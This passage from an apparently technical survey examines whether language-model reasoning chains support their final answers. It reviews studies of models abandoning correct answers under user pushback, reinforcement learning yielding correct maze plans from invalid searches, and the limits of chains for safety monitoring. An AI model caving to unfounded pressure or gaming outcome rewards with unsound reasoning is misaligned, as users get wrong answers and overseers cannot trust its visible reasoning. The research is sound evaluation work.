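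*The Answer Is Not the Argument* labelled 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 had a correct answer and no error in the reasoning, 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, and 83 had a wrong answer and an error in the reasoning. $\text{RIR}_2$ is therefore 24/154, or 15.6%, and $\text{RIR}_1$ is 24/107, or 22.4%. The two rates are much closer than in the invented example because reasoning errors were far more common, occurring in 45% of solutions instead of 18%.

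Neither ratio involves the last written state, so neither measures disagreement. The 85 items include 60 in which the answer agreed with the chain.

### When the chain stays right and the answer changes

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found a situation in which failures like those in the 20 items with a perfect chain and a wrong answer are common. They used 700 questions from each of three sets: MT-Consistency (general knowledge with four options), MMLU-Pro (14 subjects with up to ten options) and GSM8K (school mathematics with numerical answers). The model answered each question once and then faced eight rounds of pushback in random order, with the whole conversation in its context. The messages included "Are you sure?", "Most people disagree with this" and suggestions of a specific wrong answer, but none gave the model new evidence.

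For each question that the model initially answered correctly, Li and colleagues found the *first flip*, the first round in which it submitted a wrong answer. A language model that saw neither the question nor the correct answer then read the reasoning from that round and named the answer that the reasoning reached. In one case, the model was asked where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", it concluded in its reasoning that its original answer, C, was right, but it submitted D.

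The main results are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model whose separate thinking step can be switched off:

| Questions | Thinking | First flips | Chain still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 67 | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency | off | 179 | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 40 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 82 | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | on | 25 | 32.0% |

On a version of MT-Consistency without answer options, the figure was 55.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the thinking step creates the gap between chain and answer, but the counts support a weaker claim. With thinking on, the flips in which the chain was still right rose from about 23 to 34 on MT-Consistency and from 12 to 20 on MMLU-Pro. The flips in which the chain no longer reached the right answer changed much more, falling from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. Most of the jump from about 13% to 50% therefore comes from thinking preventing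 these flips.

The figure of about half also varies across runs and model sizes. In separate runs with a fixed order of messages and a different judge, the same model's chain was still right in 69% of first flips with thinking on and 23% with it off. Across five sizes of Qwen3, the figure with thinking on ranged from 51% to 82% and was higher than with thinking off at every size.

#### Checking the judge

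These results depend on how the judge read each chain, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4o reread 260 chains with the same instructions. In 100 of them, the first judge had found a right conclusion followed by a wrong answer. GPT-4o found the same conclusion in 86 of these, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1. It always found a clear conclusion when the chain and answer had both been right. Some of the apparent contradictions were therefore probably chains without a clear conclusion.

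Both judges in the audit read chains cut to 6,000 characters, so both could have missed a change of answer in the part that was cut.

#### The failed repair

As a remedy, Li and colleagues had the model write a new answer to match the chain's conclusion whenever the judge's reading of the chain differed from the submitted answer. On MT-Consistency, 13% of these interventions corrected a wrong answer and 56% replaced a right one with a wrong one, which lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, 19% corrected an answer and 35% spoiled one, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Almost nothing changed on GSM8K. Li and colleagues explain that a chain written under pressure also discusses the user's wrong suggestion, which the new answer often adopted instead of the chain's conclusion.

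In a board task, a program could replace the answer with $g(\hat{s}_n)$ directly, which avoids this problem. But a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Among the 1,000 invented items, the replacement would correct the 20 answers that followed perfect chains, spoil the 25 correct answers that followed a wrong final state, and correct any of the remaining 15 whose final state gives the right answer. Accuracy would be between 88.0% and 89.5%, compared with 88.5% before.

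#### What carries over to board tasks

The 50% figure describes questions that the model first got right and then got wrong after a user objected. A board test normally asks once and applies no pressure, so the figure does not apply there. In the invented example, a wrong answer follows only 20 of the 820 perfect chains, or 2.4%.

GSM8K is the closest of the three sets to a board task because its answers come from the last step of a calculation, much as a square can be read from the last FEN. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the chain and the answer less likely to differ. That is plausible, but with only 25 flips the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 52%, so GSM8K may not differ from the other sets.

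The failure can occur without pressure, as in the ChessQA responses where a sound analysis ends in the wrong move. The method also suits deterministic tasks. An evaluator could ask for the knight's square, reply "Are you sure?" to the answer, and have the model write out the states again. An exact checker would replace both judges. Each round needs its own three results, because the evaluator can't infer anything about the second round from a correct chain in the first.

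### Re-asking for the answer from the finished chain

Some chains end without a complete state, so the program has nothing to apply $g$ to. The evaluator can then give the model its own finished chain and ask for the answer again.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, use this to estimate whether an answer is correct. They take the problem and the finished chain, leave out the submitted answer, close the thinking section and add the words "The final answer is". The model then writes at most 16 more tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and a program compares the resulting answer with the submitted one. The check added only about 2% to the response time because the server can reuse its stored calculations for the chain.

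Their example is the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. The written reasoning correctly derives x − 2 = 8 and then x = 10, but the model submits 8, an intermediate value. When asked again, it answers 10.

On five sets of mathematics problems and six models, the two answers matched for 87.6% of correct responses and 24.7% of incorrect ones. To test whether the chain was responsible for this difference, Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure with only the question, and with a shuffled chain. The resulting score ranked a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time with the real chain, 73% with the question alone and 68% with the shuffled chain. Guessing would give 50%. So the chain contributes, but the question alone provides much of the improvement over guessing.

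Re-asking shows what the model would answer next, which isn't always what the chain implies. If the last FEN has the knight on h3, a capable model may correct the mistake and answer f3. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a study of students' errors, removes the final answer from a flawed solution and tells a model to follow the student's logic without correcting it. It still needs a separate category for continuations that reach the correct answer.

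Re-asking with new wording can also change the answer. Even without random sampling, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer both times on only 77% of the MATH500 problems. In a board task with a complete last state, $g(\hat{s}_n)$ is therefore the better test of agreement. Re-asking is more useful afterwards, as evidence about why the reasoning and the submitted answer disagreed.

### Sorting mismatches into categories

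*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for mismatches in transcripts of AI safety tests, where there is often no single right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each transcript, goes through a list of questions in order, and assigns the first category that fits. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent in a board task.

| Category | Santano's definition, shortened | In a board task |
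|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question. | No written states |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues in incompatible directions. | Two different states for one ply |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and leads nowhere. | Malformed states |
| Reasoning reversal | The conclusion points one way and the answer another. | The last state disagrees with the answer. |
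| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores points that the reasoning raised. | The chain deletes a castling right, but the answer lists castling as legal. |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer. | States for only a few of the plies |

Two of the six categories, reversal and abandonment, correspond to disagreement between the reasoning and the answer. The other four describe gaps or errors within the reasoning, which coverage and the replay already measure. A total across all six would combine the two kinds of problem.

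Santano's reported rates, which range from 0% to 26% depending on the model and the test, are totals of this kind. Most of the flagged transcripts had absent or perfunctory reasoning, and one had no reasoning text for the answer to contradict. The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which provides only summaries of its reasoning. In one of its transcripts, the summary ended with a suggestion that a piece of text came from an evaluation, but the model then chose "pretraining". The answer appears to clearly reverse the reasoning, though the summary may have left out a final change of mind.

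Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts, many of them altered to contain a particular fault. The scanner detected about three-quarters of the reversals but none of the five contradictions.

Assigning each wrong answer to the first category that fits can also make the results depend on the order of the tests. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, sorted the wrong answers of twelve models on mathematics problems in eleven languages and found that half of these answers showed evidence for more than one category. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. One category's share ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order.

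Human readers agreed with Beesetty's judging model almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, but hardly better than chance on whether it belonged to the main category. Two groups of human readers agreed with each other much better on the category. When Beesetty gave the judging model the same instructions as the humans, its agreement with the second group rose to nearly that level, so most of the earlier disagreement came from the original prompt. An evaluator who wants categories should record a separate yes or no for each one and give people and models the same written definitions.

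### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose the last FEN puts the knight on f3 and the program records the answer as g1. The model may have copied the wrong square, switched to a different square after writing the FEN, or produced g1 without using the FEN. The program may also have misread a sentence such as "The knight is on f3, having come from g1".

Format errors are the easiest to rule out, because the evaluator only has to read the raw response. They can be a large part of the total. Five models lost 231 answer points on the engineering benchmark of Gull and colleagues, 71 of them on responses with no readable final answer. A lenient parser causes the opposite error, where a response with no final answer gets credit. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) disabled parts of models during generation, and its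 scoring program took the last number in any response without an answer line. It marked 11 such responses correct. The evaluator should count responses with no readable answer separately, not as disagreements.

When a model miscopies its result into the submitted answer, the reasoning typically contains a clear result but no argument for the one submitted. The wrong answer is often something nearby, such as an adjacent square or a value from an earlier step. If the slip was a one-off, asking again usually produces the result from the reasoning. If the same slip appears in every attempt, the model is probably misreading its own notation, and asking again may repeat the error.

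Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, read 583 responses in which Llama-3.3-70B got a mathematics problem wrong. In 37 of them (6.3%), the model had derived the right conclusion and then written a different final answer. In 38, it had derived several candidates and picked the wrong one, which is a reasoning error rather than a copying error. A model can make the same error in a chess chain if it is asked about the knight from g1 and submits the other knight's square.

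A model may change its mind after writing its last state. For example, it may write "wait, that knight went back to g1" without writing a new FEN, so the extractor keeps the old one. The evaluator should therefore read everything after the last state, including the visible response. If that text makes a definite claim about the board, the program can check the claim against the true state. If the text shows no change of mind, the evaluator can only guess that one occurred.

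Answers that the model reached by a route other than its written reasoning are the hardest to identify. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items in a long string and read 697 reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer or none. In 434 of them, the number the model returned could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In 57, the model named an answer before counting and then wrote checks that confirmed it. In 55 others, the model failed to deliver its answer in the visible response.

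A correct answer can also come from somewhere other than the written reasoning. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was correct. However, some of the chains Dai and Fan read were providers' summaries, which may have left out the counting. It is also unusually hard for a model to keep its place when counting identical items, whereas each chess move is distinct.

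In the 25 invented items with a wrong last state and a correct answer, the model may have reached the answer without relying on its written states. How strongly they suggest this depends on the question. If the question is whose turn it is, a model that guesses without using its chain will be right half the time. If it asks for one of 64 squares, the model more likely worked out the square from the moves in the prompt, or corrected its board without saying so, than guessed correctly. The evaluator can ask the same question again with no chain allowed. If the model still gives the right square, it can find the square without the written states, although that doesn't prove it did so the first time.

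## What final-answer scoring hides

Final-answer scoring grades only the submitted answer, not the chain of reasoning. It is easy to run and objective, and most benchmarks rely on it. But a chain with wrong steps can still end in the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which models reason from a supplied text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step that was not true to the text still reached the right answer. In some of these chains the model had fallen back on prior knowledge, and in others it had corrected itself in a later step.

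### Errors that vanish before the last ply

From the opening position, play g1f3, g8f6, f3g1 and f6g8. Each side brings out a knight and takes it back. A model that first puts White's knight on h3 could write these states:

| Ply | Move | White's knight, true | White's knight, written | Global check | Local check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1f3 | f3 | h3 | fail | fail |
| 2 | g8f6 | f3 | h3 | fail | pass |
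| 3 | f3g1 | g1 | g1 | pass | undefined |
| 4 | f6g8 | g1 | g1 | pass | pass |

The error disappears at ply 3. On the model's own board, f3 is empty, so the rules give no next state. But the move ends on g1, which a knight can reach from h3, so a model could easily put the knight back there despite the mismatch. The final FEN is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 4 3`, which is correct in all six fields. Even a grader who checks the complete final position would give full marks to a chain with half its states wrong.

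Some tasks erase errors more readily than others. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe the general pattern with the equation

$$e_{t+1} = J_t\,e_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the gap between the model's state and the true one, $J_t$ is the effect of the next step on that gap, and $\varepsilon_t$ is any new error. Early mistakes fade if each step shrinks the gap, and they can grow if a step stretches it. Cai and colleagues offer this only as a way of thinking about the problem, since a reasoning state is not usually a list of numbers.

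In a board task, a correctly applied move can erase an earlier error only if it turns two different states into the same state. A capture in chess can do this by removing a misidentified piece, like the one on c6. A turn of a Rubik's cube only rearranges the stickers, so two different cubes stay different. If a model writes a wrong cube and applies every later turn correctly, its final cube must be wrong. A correct final cube therefore means that every state was right or that the model made at least two local errors.

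Two errors can also cancel in ordinary arithmetic. An account holds 40, receives a deposit of 25 and then pays out 10. A model writes balances of 75 and then 55, when the true balances are 65 and 55. It added ten too much and then subtracted ten too much. A replay would label the second step a repair.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts solutions with such offsetting slips as "false positives", meaning correct answers with faulty working. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an even luckier example, in which a solver simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4.

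### Answers that owe little to the chain

An error may persist to the end of the reasoning and still leave the final answer correct, because the question doesn't depend on it. The black knight left behind on b8 is one example. Another, from Mang and colleagues, is a solver who finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks only for the absolute value of x.

If a question has few possible answers, a model can also guess. Imagine a model that writes a fully correct chain, followed by the right answer, on 60% of items. On the other 40% it loses track and picks one of $k$ options at random. Its accuracy is $0.6 + 0.4/k$, and the share of its correct answers that follow a wrong chain is

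$$\frac{0.4/k}{0.6 + 0.4/k}.$$

| Options | Answer accuracy | Correct answers with a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 14% |
| 64 | 60.6% | 1% |

The model tracks the state equally well in all three rows.

Some prompts contain the final answer. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen3-4B to move seven disks from peg A to peg C in the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. At move 23 the model tried to move disk 5 from A to C, where, according to the researchers, there was already a smaller disk, disk 3. It made more invalid moves, and at move 63 it stated that all the disks were on C, the final state specified in the prompt.

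No legal solution is that short, but the final position the response announced is exactly the one the prompt asked for. A grader who read only that position would have marked the response correct. *BeyondBench* gave it zero, and the simulator that Shojaee and colleagues used would also have rejected it.

The printed account of this case also contains a mistake. Srivastava and colleagues write that the first 22 moves were correct, but they list disk 5 on peg A after those moves. In the standard solution, disk 5 moves to C at move 16. Move 23 is illegal either way, since a model can't move disk 5 from A if the disk is already on C.

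A version of the same model that reasons at length made 89 correct moves, by the researchers' count, before it stopped tracking the disks correctly, but it also scored zero. Final-answer scoring hides how far a failed chain got and the errors in a successful one.

Finally, a model may be able to produce the answer without any written reasoning. Mang and colleagues noticed solutions in which the working goes nowhere and the correct result then appears without a derivation, a jump they call a *miracle step*. To see where the results might come from, they had a model with 4 billion parameters answer with no working and kept its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of faulty working.

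Random guessing can't explain the result, even with 64 tries. On the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect the model had memorised answers during training, though they say the evidence is only a correlation.

### How the question changes what stays hidden

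The evaluator can't control what a model has memorised, but can choose what to ask. Suppose three chains each get the same four plies wrong in a different way. In chain A, White's knight stands on h3 for two plies, as above. In chain B, the model forgets to move Black's knight back, so it ends on f6. In chain C, the model deletes White's kingside castling right at ply 1 and never restores it. In each case, the model submits the answer implied by the last state it wrote.

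| Question | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it White's turn? | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| What stands on g8? | hidden | exposed | hidden |
| What is the final FEN? | hidden | exposed | exposed |
| What is the FEN after every ply? | exposed | exposed | exposed |

The question about g8 exposes the error in chain B only because g8 is one of the two squares that chain B gets wrong. If the evaluator picked a square at random, the chance of exposing the error would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. Asking about a square that the moves have touched is much more likely to expose it, and asking for the whole position would always expose it.

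Checking only the final FEN still misses errors that later moves erase. To catch these, the evaluator can cut the move list at a random ply, so that the model sometimes has to report a knight's position while it is away from its starting square. Asking for every position gives the most information, but it makes the answer long and requires the grader to check a list of states instead of one result.

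### Checking whole searches through a maze

Valmeekam and colleagues measured how often correct answers follow faulty chains of reasoning in a setting where a program can check every line. They used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with its vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They started training from random values, so the models were never trained on ordinary text.

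Each problem is a maze of 30 by 30 cells, with a start, a goal and some walls. The model writes a search and then a plan, which is a path from start to goal. Any path through free cells counts as correct, even if a shorter one exists.

The search follows A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. A* keeps an *open list* of cells it has found but not yet explored and a *closed list* of cells it has explored. It gives each cell $n$ the score

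$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It takes the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list, adds the free neighbours of that cell to the open list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The training chains record this as lines such as `create x y cG cH` and `close x y cG cH`, which give the cell's coordinates and the two parts of its score.

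The validator replays these lines on its own open and closed lists. It rejects a chain for any of seven errors:

- a line that it can't parse
- an operation on a wall
- a new cell that isn't next to the one just closed
- a second attempt to close the same cell
- an attempt to close a cell that isn't on the open list
- a search that never closes the goal
- a plan that differs from the path the search found

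The last error occurs when the final answer doesn't match the chain, while the others are errors in the search itself. Any single error makes the whole chain invalid.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm. These mazes have no loops, so only one route joins any two cells without doubling back. They trained a second model on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls, which can have loops. They then repeated both training runs with *swapped* chains, in which each maze kept its own correct plan but was paired with the search from a different maze.

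The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. The columns headed "valid" show how many of the correct plans followed a valid chain. Chains from the swapped models were never valid.

| Test mazes | Wilson model | Valid | Wilson, swapped | Random-wall model | Valid | Random-wall, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9 | 97.7 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 89.0 | 45.8 |
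| Kruskal (no loops) | 83.2 | 97.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 93.0 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 54.0 | 92.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 85.4 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.0 | – | 11.7 | 62.1 | 85.2 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 |

When each model was tested on the kind of maze it had trained on, 2.3% of the Wilson model's correct plans and 18.9% of the random-wall model's came after an invalid chain. Final-answer scoring would have counted all of these plans as successes.

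The gap was wider on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose searches took 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct plans came after a valid chain. That share fell to 61.7% for searches of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and to 51.8% for searches of 4,000 to 4,500. The model solved only 16.2% of the 500 mazes in the hardest group, so the 51.8% is based on 81 plans and has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 62%.

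#### Swapped chains

The swapped models did about as well as the ordinary ones or better on nearly every kind of maze, although their chains described other mazes. A model trained on plans alone solved only 10.0% of the Wilson mazes, so writing a search first helped a great deal even when the search was for a different maze. The result held when the researchers retrained the random-wall models from different starting values. The swapped model then solved 86.8% of the random-wall mazes, and the ordinary one solved 64.9%.

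With 50,000 Wilson mazes, swapping some of the chains lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them returned it to its original level or higher. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the chains' consistency matters more for accuracy than their correctness.

Flawed chains lowered accuracy more in *Shape of Thought* (2025), which trained Gemma-2B, a small pretrained model, on mathematics problems. Accuracy held up when up to a quarter of the training solutions were flawed, then fell steadily as that share grew. Even when every solution was flawed, accuracy dropped by only 0.09.

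#### Reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. The random-wall model's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct plans with a valid chain fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures gives the shares of all test mazes:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, valid chain | 45.6% | 38.7% |
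| Correct plan, invalid chain | 10.6% | 50.4% |
| Wrong plan | 43.8% | 10.9% |

Scoring only the plans shows a large improvement, but the model solved fewer mazes with a valid search than before. The whole net gain came from correct plans that followed invalid searches.

Across all five kinds of maze, the share of chains whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. Leaving out a `create` line can also cause this error, so the model may have learned to skip steps rather than to write false ones. That would be less worrying, but the error counts don't separate the two.

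Reinforcement learning didn't always have this effect. The Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of valid chains among its correct plans rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. One possible reason for the difference is that Wilson mazes have only one direct route, unlike mazes with loops, which offer several correct ones.

### How far the maze results reach

Valmeekam and colleagues take these results to show that a valid chain does not reliably predict a correct answer and that chains can help a model without meaning anything to a reader. They suggest that the extra tokens may work like an addition to the prompt that happens to make the right answer more likely. They advise against relying on chains to monitor models in safety-critical settings.

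In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, much the same group (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that calling such text "thinking" creates false confidence and misdirects research. They don't extend the argument to tool calls, which have effects outside the model.

In Wilson mazes, 97.7% of correct plans followed valid chains, which fits this reading poorly. Valmeekam and colleagues reason that if valid chains reliably predicted correct plans, all correct plans would follow valid chains. The Wilson maze result fails that standard, but someone who assumed that every correct plan had a valid chain would have been wrong only about once in 43 cases.

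The all-or-nothing criterion also makes the chains look less accurate than their individual lines are. Each operation takes about five tokens, so the longest searches contain roughly 850 operations. If errors were independent, a 51.8% chance of a flawless search would mean the model got 99.92% of operations right. In the training range, with about 450 operations per search, the same calculation gives 99.97%. With 99.97% of operations right, 78% of the longest searches would still be flawless, so length explains part of the drop to 51.8%, but probably not all.

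In mazes with loops, the validator can also reject a sound search because the model took a different correct route. But none of its seven error types covers closing cells in the wrong order, even though choosing the cell with the lowest score is the main idea of A*. A "valid" chain is therefore a legal search, but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

The models were also small and knew nothing but mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues ran a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about 20 times larger, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written in English sentences. They regard the results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but the differences are considerable. These are the percentages of mazes solved:

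| Trained on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct chains | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped chains | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

With correct chains, every correct plan on the three loop-free kinds of maze followed a valid chain. The exceptions were unfamiliar mazes with loops, where only 33.7% and 6.6% of the correct plans had valid chains. On depth-first mazes, correct chains added 21 percentage points over plans alone, while swapped chains added nothing. The researchers note that Qwen3 may have been trained on mazes before, which would explain why it did so well from plans alone.

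The maze experiments show that answer accuracy can rise while the chains get worse, and that a model can learn to give good answers after irrelevant chains, but they don't show that a model trained on correct chains ignores them. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that a chain can have a meaning for the reader, but argue that it doesn't have to.

### Why studies of mathematics disagree

Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026) that mismatches between reasoning and answer were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, for all the models they tested. They found mismatches common in pairwise judging, where a model criticises two responses and picks the one it judges better. Flawed criticism accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter model's.

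Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. A model can pick the better of two responses by luck, but it is unlikely to guess the right number or formula. Similarly, in the guessing model above, 25% of correct answers follow a wrong chain when there are two options, compared with 1% when there are 64.

Other results for mathematics are much less reassuring. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of correct answers on GSM8K, depending on which of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote them. GSM8K is easier than MATH-500, and its answers are also numbers. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) had people grade solutions to olympiad problems and concluded that final-answer scoring grossly overestimates reasoning ability. Among the expert-labelled physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 15.6%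 of those with correct answers contained an error in the reasoning.

Most of these problems have a large answer space, so its size can't explain this spread. A large answer space rules out lucky guesses, but a model can still recall the answer or make a mistake that doesn't change it.

The studies also disagree about what counts as flawed. Mang and colleagues sorted faulty solutions with correct answers into six categories, whose counts add up to 131:

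| Category | Count |
|---|---|
| Skipped a required condition, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero | 34 |
| Unsound method that happened to give the right number | 22 |
| General rule inferred from a few cases | 21 |
| Miracle step | 21 |
| Unproved assumption that was true | 18 |
| Error that didn't affect the answer | 15 |

In the first, third and fifth categories, which make up 73 of the 131, the solver failed to justify something that turned out to be true. A strict examiner would deduct marks for this, but a judge who looks only for false statements might find nothing wrong. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), another human-labelled study of mathematics, likewise found that logical fallacies and guesses made up most of the errors in flawed solutions.

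The other studies also differ in what they count as flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* called reasoning flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. In pairwise judging, a criticism could count as flawed because it was trivial, even if it was true. In *ENGTRACE*, nearly all the errors in reasoning that reached a correct answer were calculation slips.

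The rate of faulty working also depends on the choice of problems. Mang and colleagues tested leading models on 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only through faulty working. GPT-5's working was faulty in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Such questions make shortcuts more likely, so these rates don't apply to mathematics in general. MATH-500 is a broader and easier set, and strong models can solve most of it with sound working.

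The low figure for MATH-500 also depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution, and a judge that misses subtle gaps will report few mismatches. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked their pairwise judging method against 49 hand-labelled examples, but none of these contained mathematics.

The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that when a capable model solves a routine problem with many possible answers, outright false steps are uncommon behind correct answers, while gaps in the argument are much more common. They become more frequent as problems get harder and models weaker. An exact state check avoids the dispute over definitions, but it doesn't cover most of what Mang and colleagues counted, because applying a given chess move requires no proof.

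### When the final answer is enough

Final-answer scoring works well for ranking models on a demanding output, such as the complete FEN after a long list of random moves. Let $A$ be a model's answer accuracy, $S$ the share of items with a correct answer and a fully correct chain, and $H$ the share with a correct answer but an error in the chain, so that $A = S + H$. If $H$ is at most $h$ for two models and their answer accuracies differ by more than $h$, the model with the higher $A$ also has the higher $S$. An evaluator can estimate $h$ by replaying a sample of chains and then score the rest by their answers alone.

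The random-wall model shows how the ranking can go wrong. Reinforcement learning raised its answer accuracy by 33 points, but $S$ fell, and $H$ was 50% after training.

Taking many attempts at each problem has a similar effect. If a model can't solve a problem properly but gets the right answer in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts is over 99.99%. Mang and colleagues measured this effect on the 2024 AIME with a small model trained to produce correct answers. When they required sound working, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell by 31 points to 26.7%. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that drawing more samples doesn't reduce the share of correct answers that have faulty working.

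Final answers are a poor basis for rewarding reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. It counted a mathematics problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and a chain of reasoning that another model accepted, and found that rewarding answers could improve this score too. That makes sense when sound chains reach the right answer more often than faulty ones, because the reward then indirectly favours sound chains. This account fits the Wilson model but not the random-wall model.

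Mang and colleagues tried rewarding the working directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to grade solutions with it. Compared with rewarding answers alone, this cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50 and raised the 26.7% figure to 62.6%. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the model wrote out more of its working. In a deterministic task, an exact checker could supply such a reward without a marking scheme or a grading model.

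A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the earlier states are correct. If someone wants to use the position a model wrote for ply 30 of a 60-ply game, a program has to check that position directly, because a correct FEN at ply 60 is weak evidence that it is right.

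## Testing whether the answer depended on the written steps

An exact checker can show that every written state is correct, but not that the model used any of them to reach its answer. The prompt contains the starting position and every move, so the model may have computed the answer directly from the prompt, even if its written chain is fully correct.

A wrong chain can be more informative than a correct one. Suppose a model writes that the move g1f3 puts the knight on h3, keeps it there for the rest of the game and answers h3. A model working straight from the moves would have answered f3, so this one probably used the wrong position it had written. We can't be sure, because a single misreading of the prompt could have caused both errors.

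Evaluators can cut a model's written reasoning short or change one of the states in it, then see what answer the model gives. They don't need to wait for the model to make a mistake on its own.

### Cutting the chain short

For a list of 15 plies and a reasoning chain with a FEN after each one, the evaluator keeps the first five FENs, closes the thinking section and makes the model answer immediately. The evaluator then repeats this with six FENs, seven, and so on. With no FENs, the test measures what the model can do from the prompt alone.

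If the model gives the right square after five FENs, it can apply the last ten plies without writing out the positions. That doesn't prove it ignored the last ten FENs in the original run, since it may use them when they are available even if it doesn't need them. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because cutting the chain off abruptly produces unusual text, which may itself cause the error.

Qinan Yu and colleagues turned this test into a score in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Let $y$ be the answer the model gave after its full chain of $T$ tokens, and $p_k$ the probability it gives to $y$ when it has only the question and the first $k$ tokens. The *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) is

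$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

Bernoulli($p$) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. CIR is about 0.8 if $y$ is almost impossible until the model has 80% of its chain and almost certain after that, and about 0 if $y$ is almost certain from the start.

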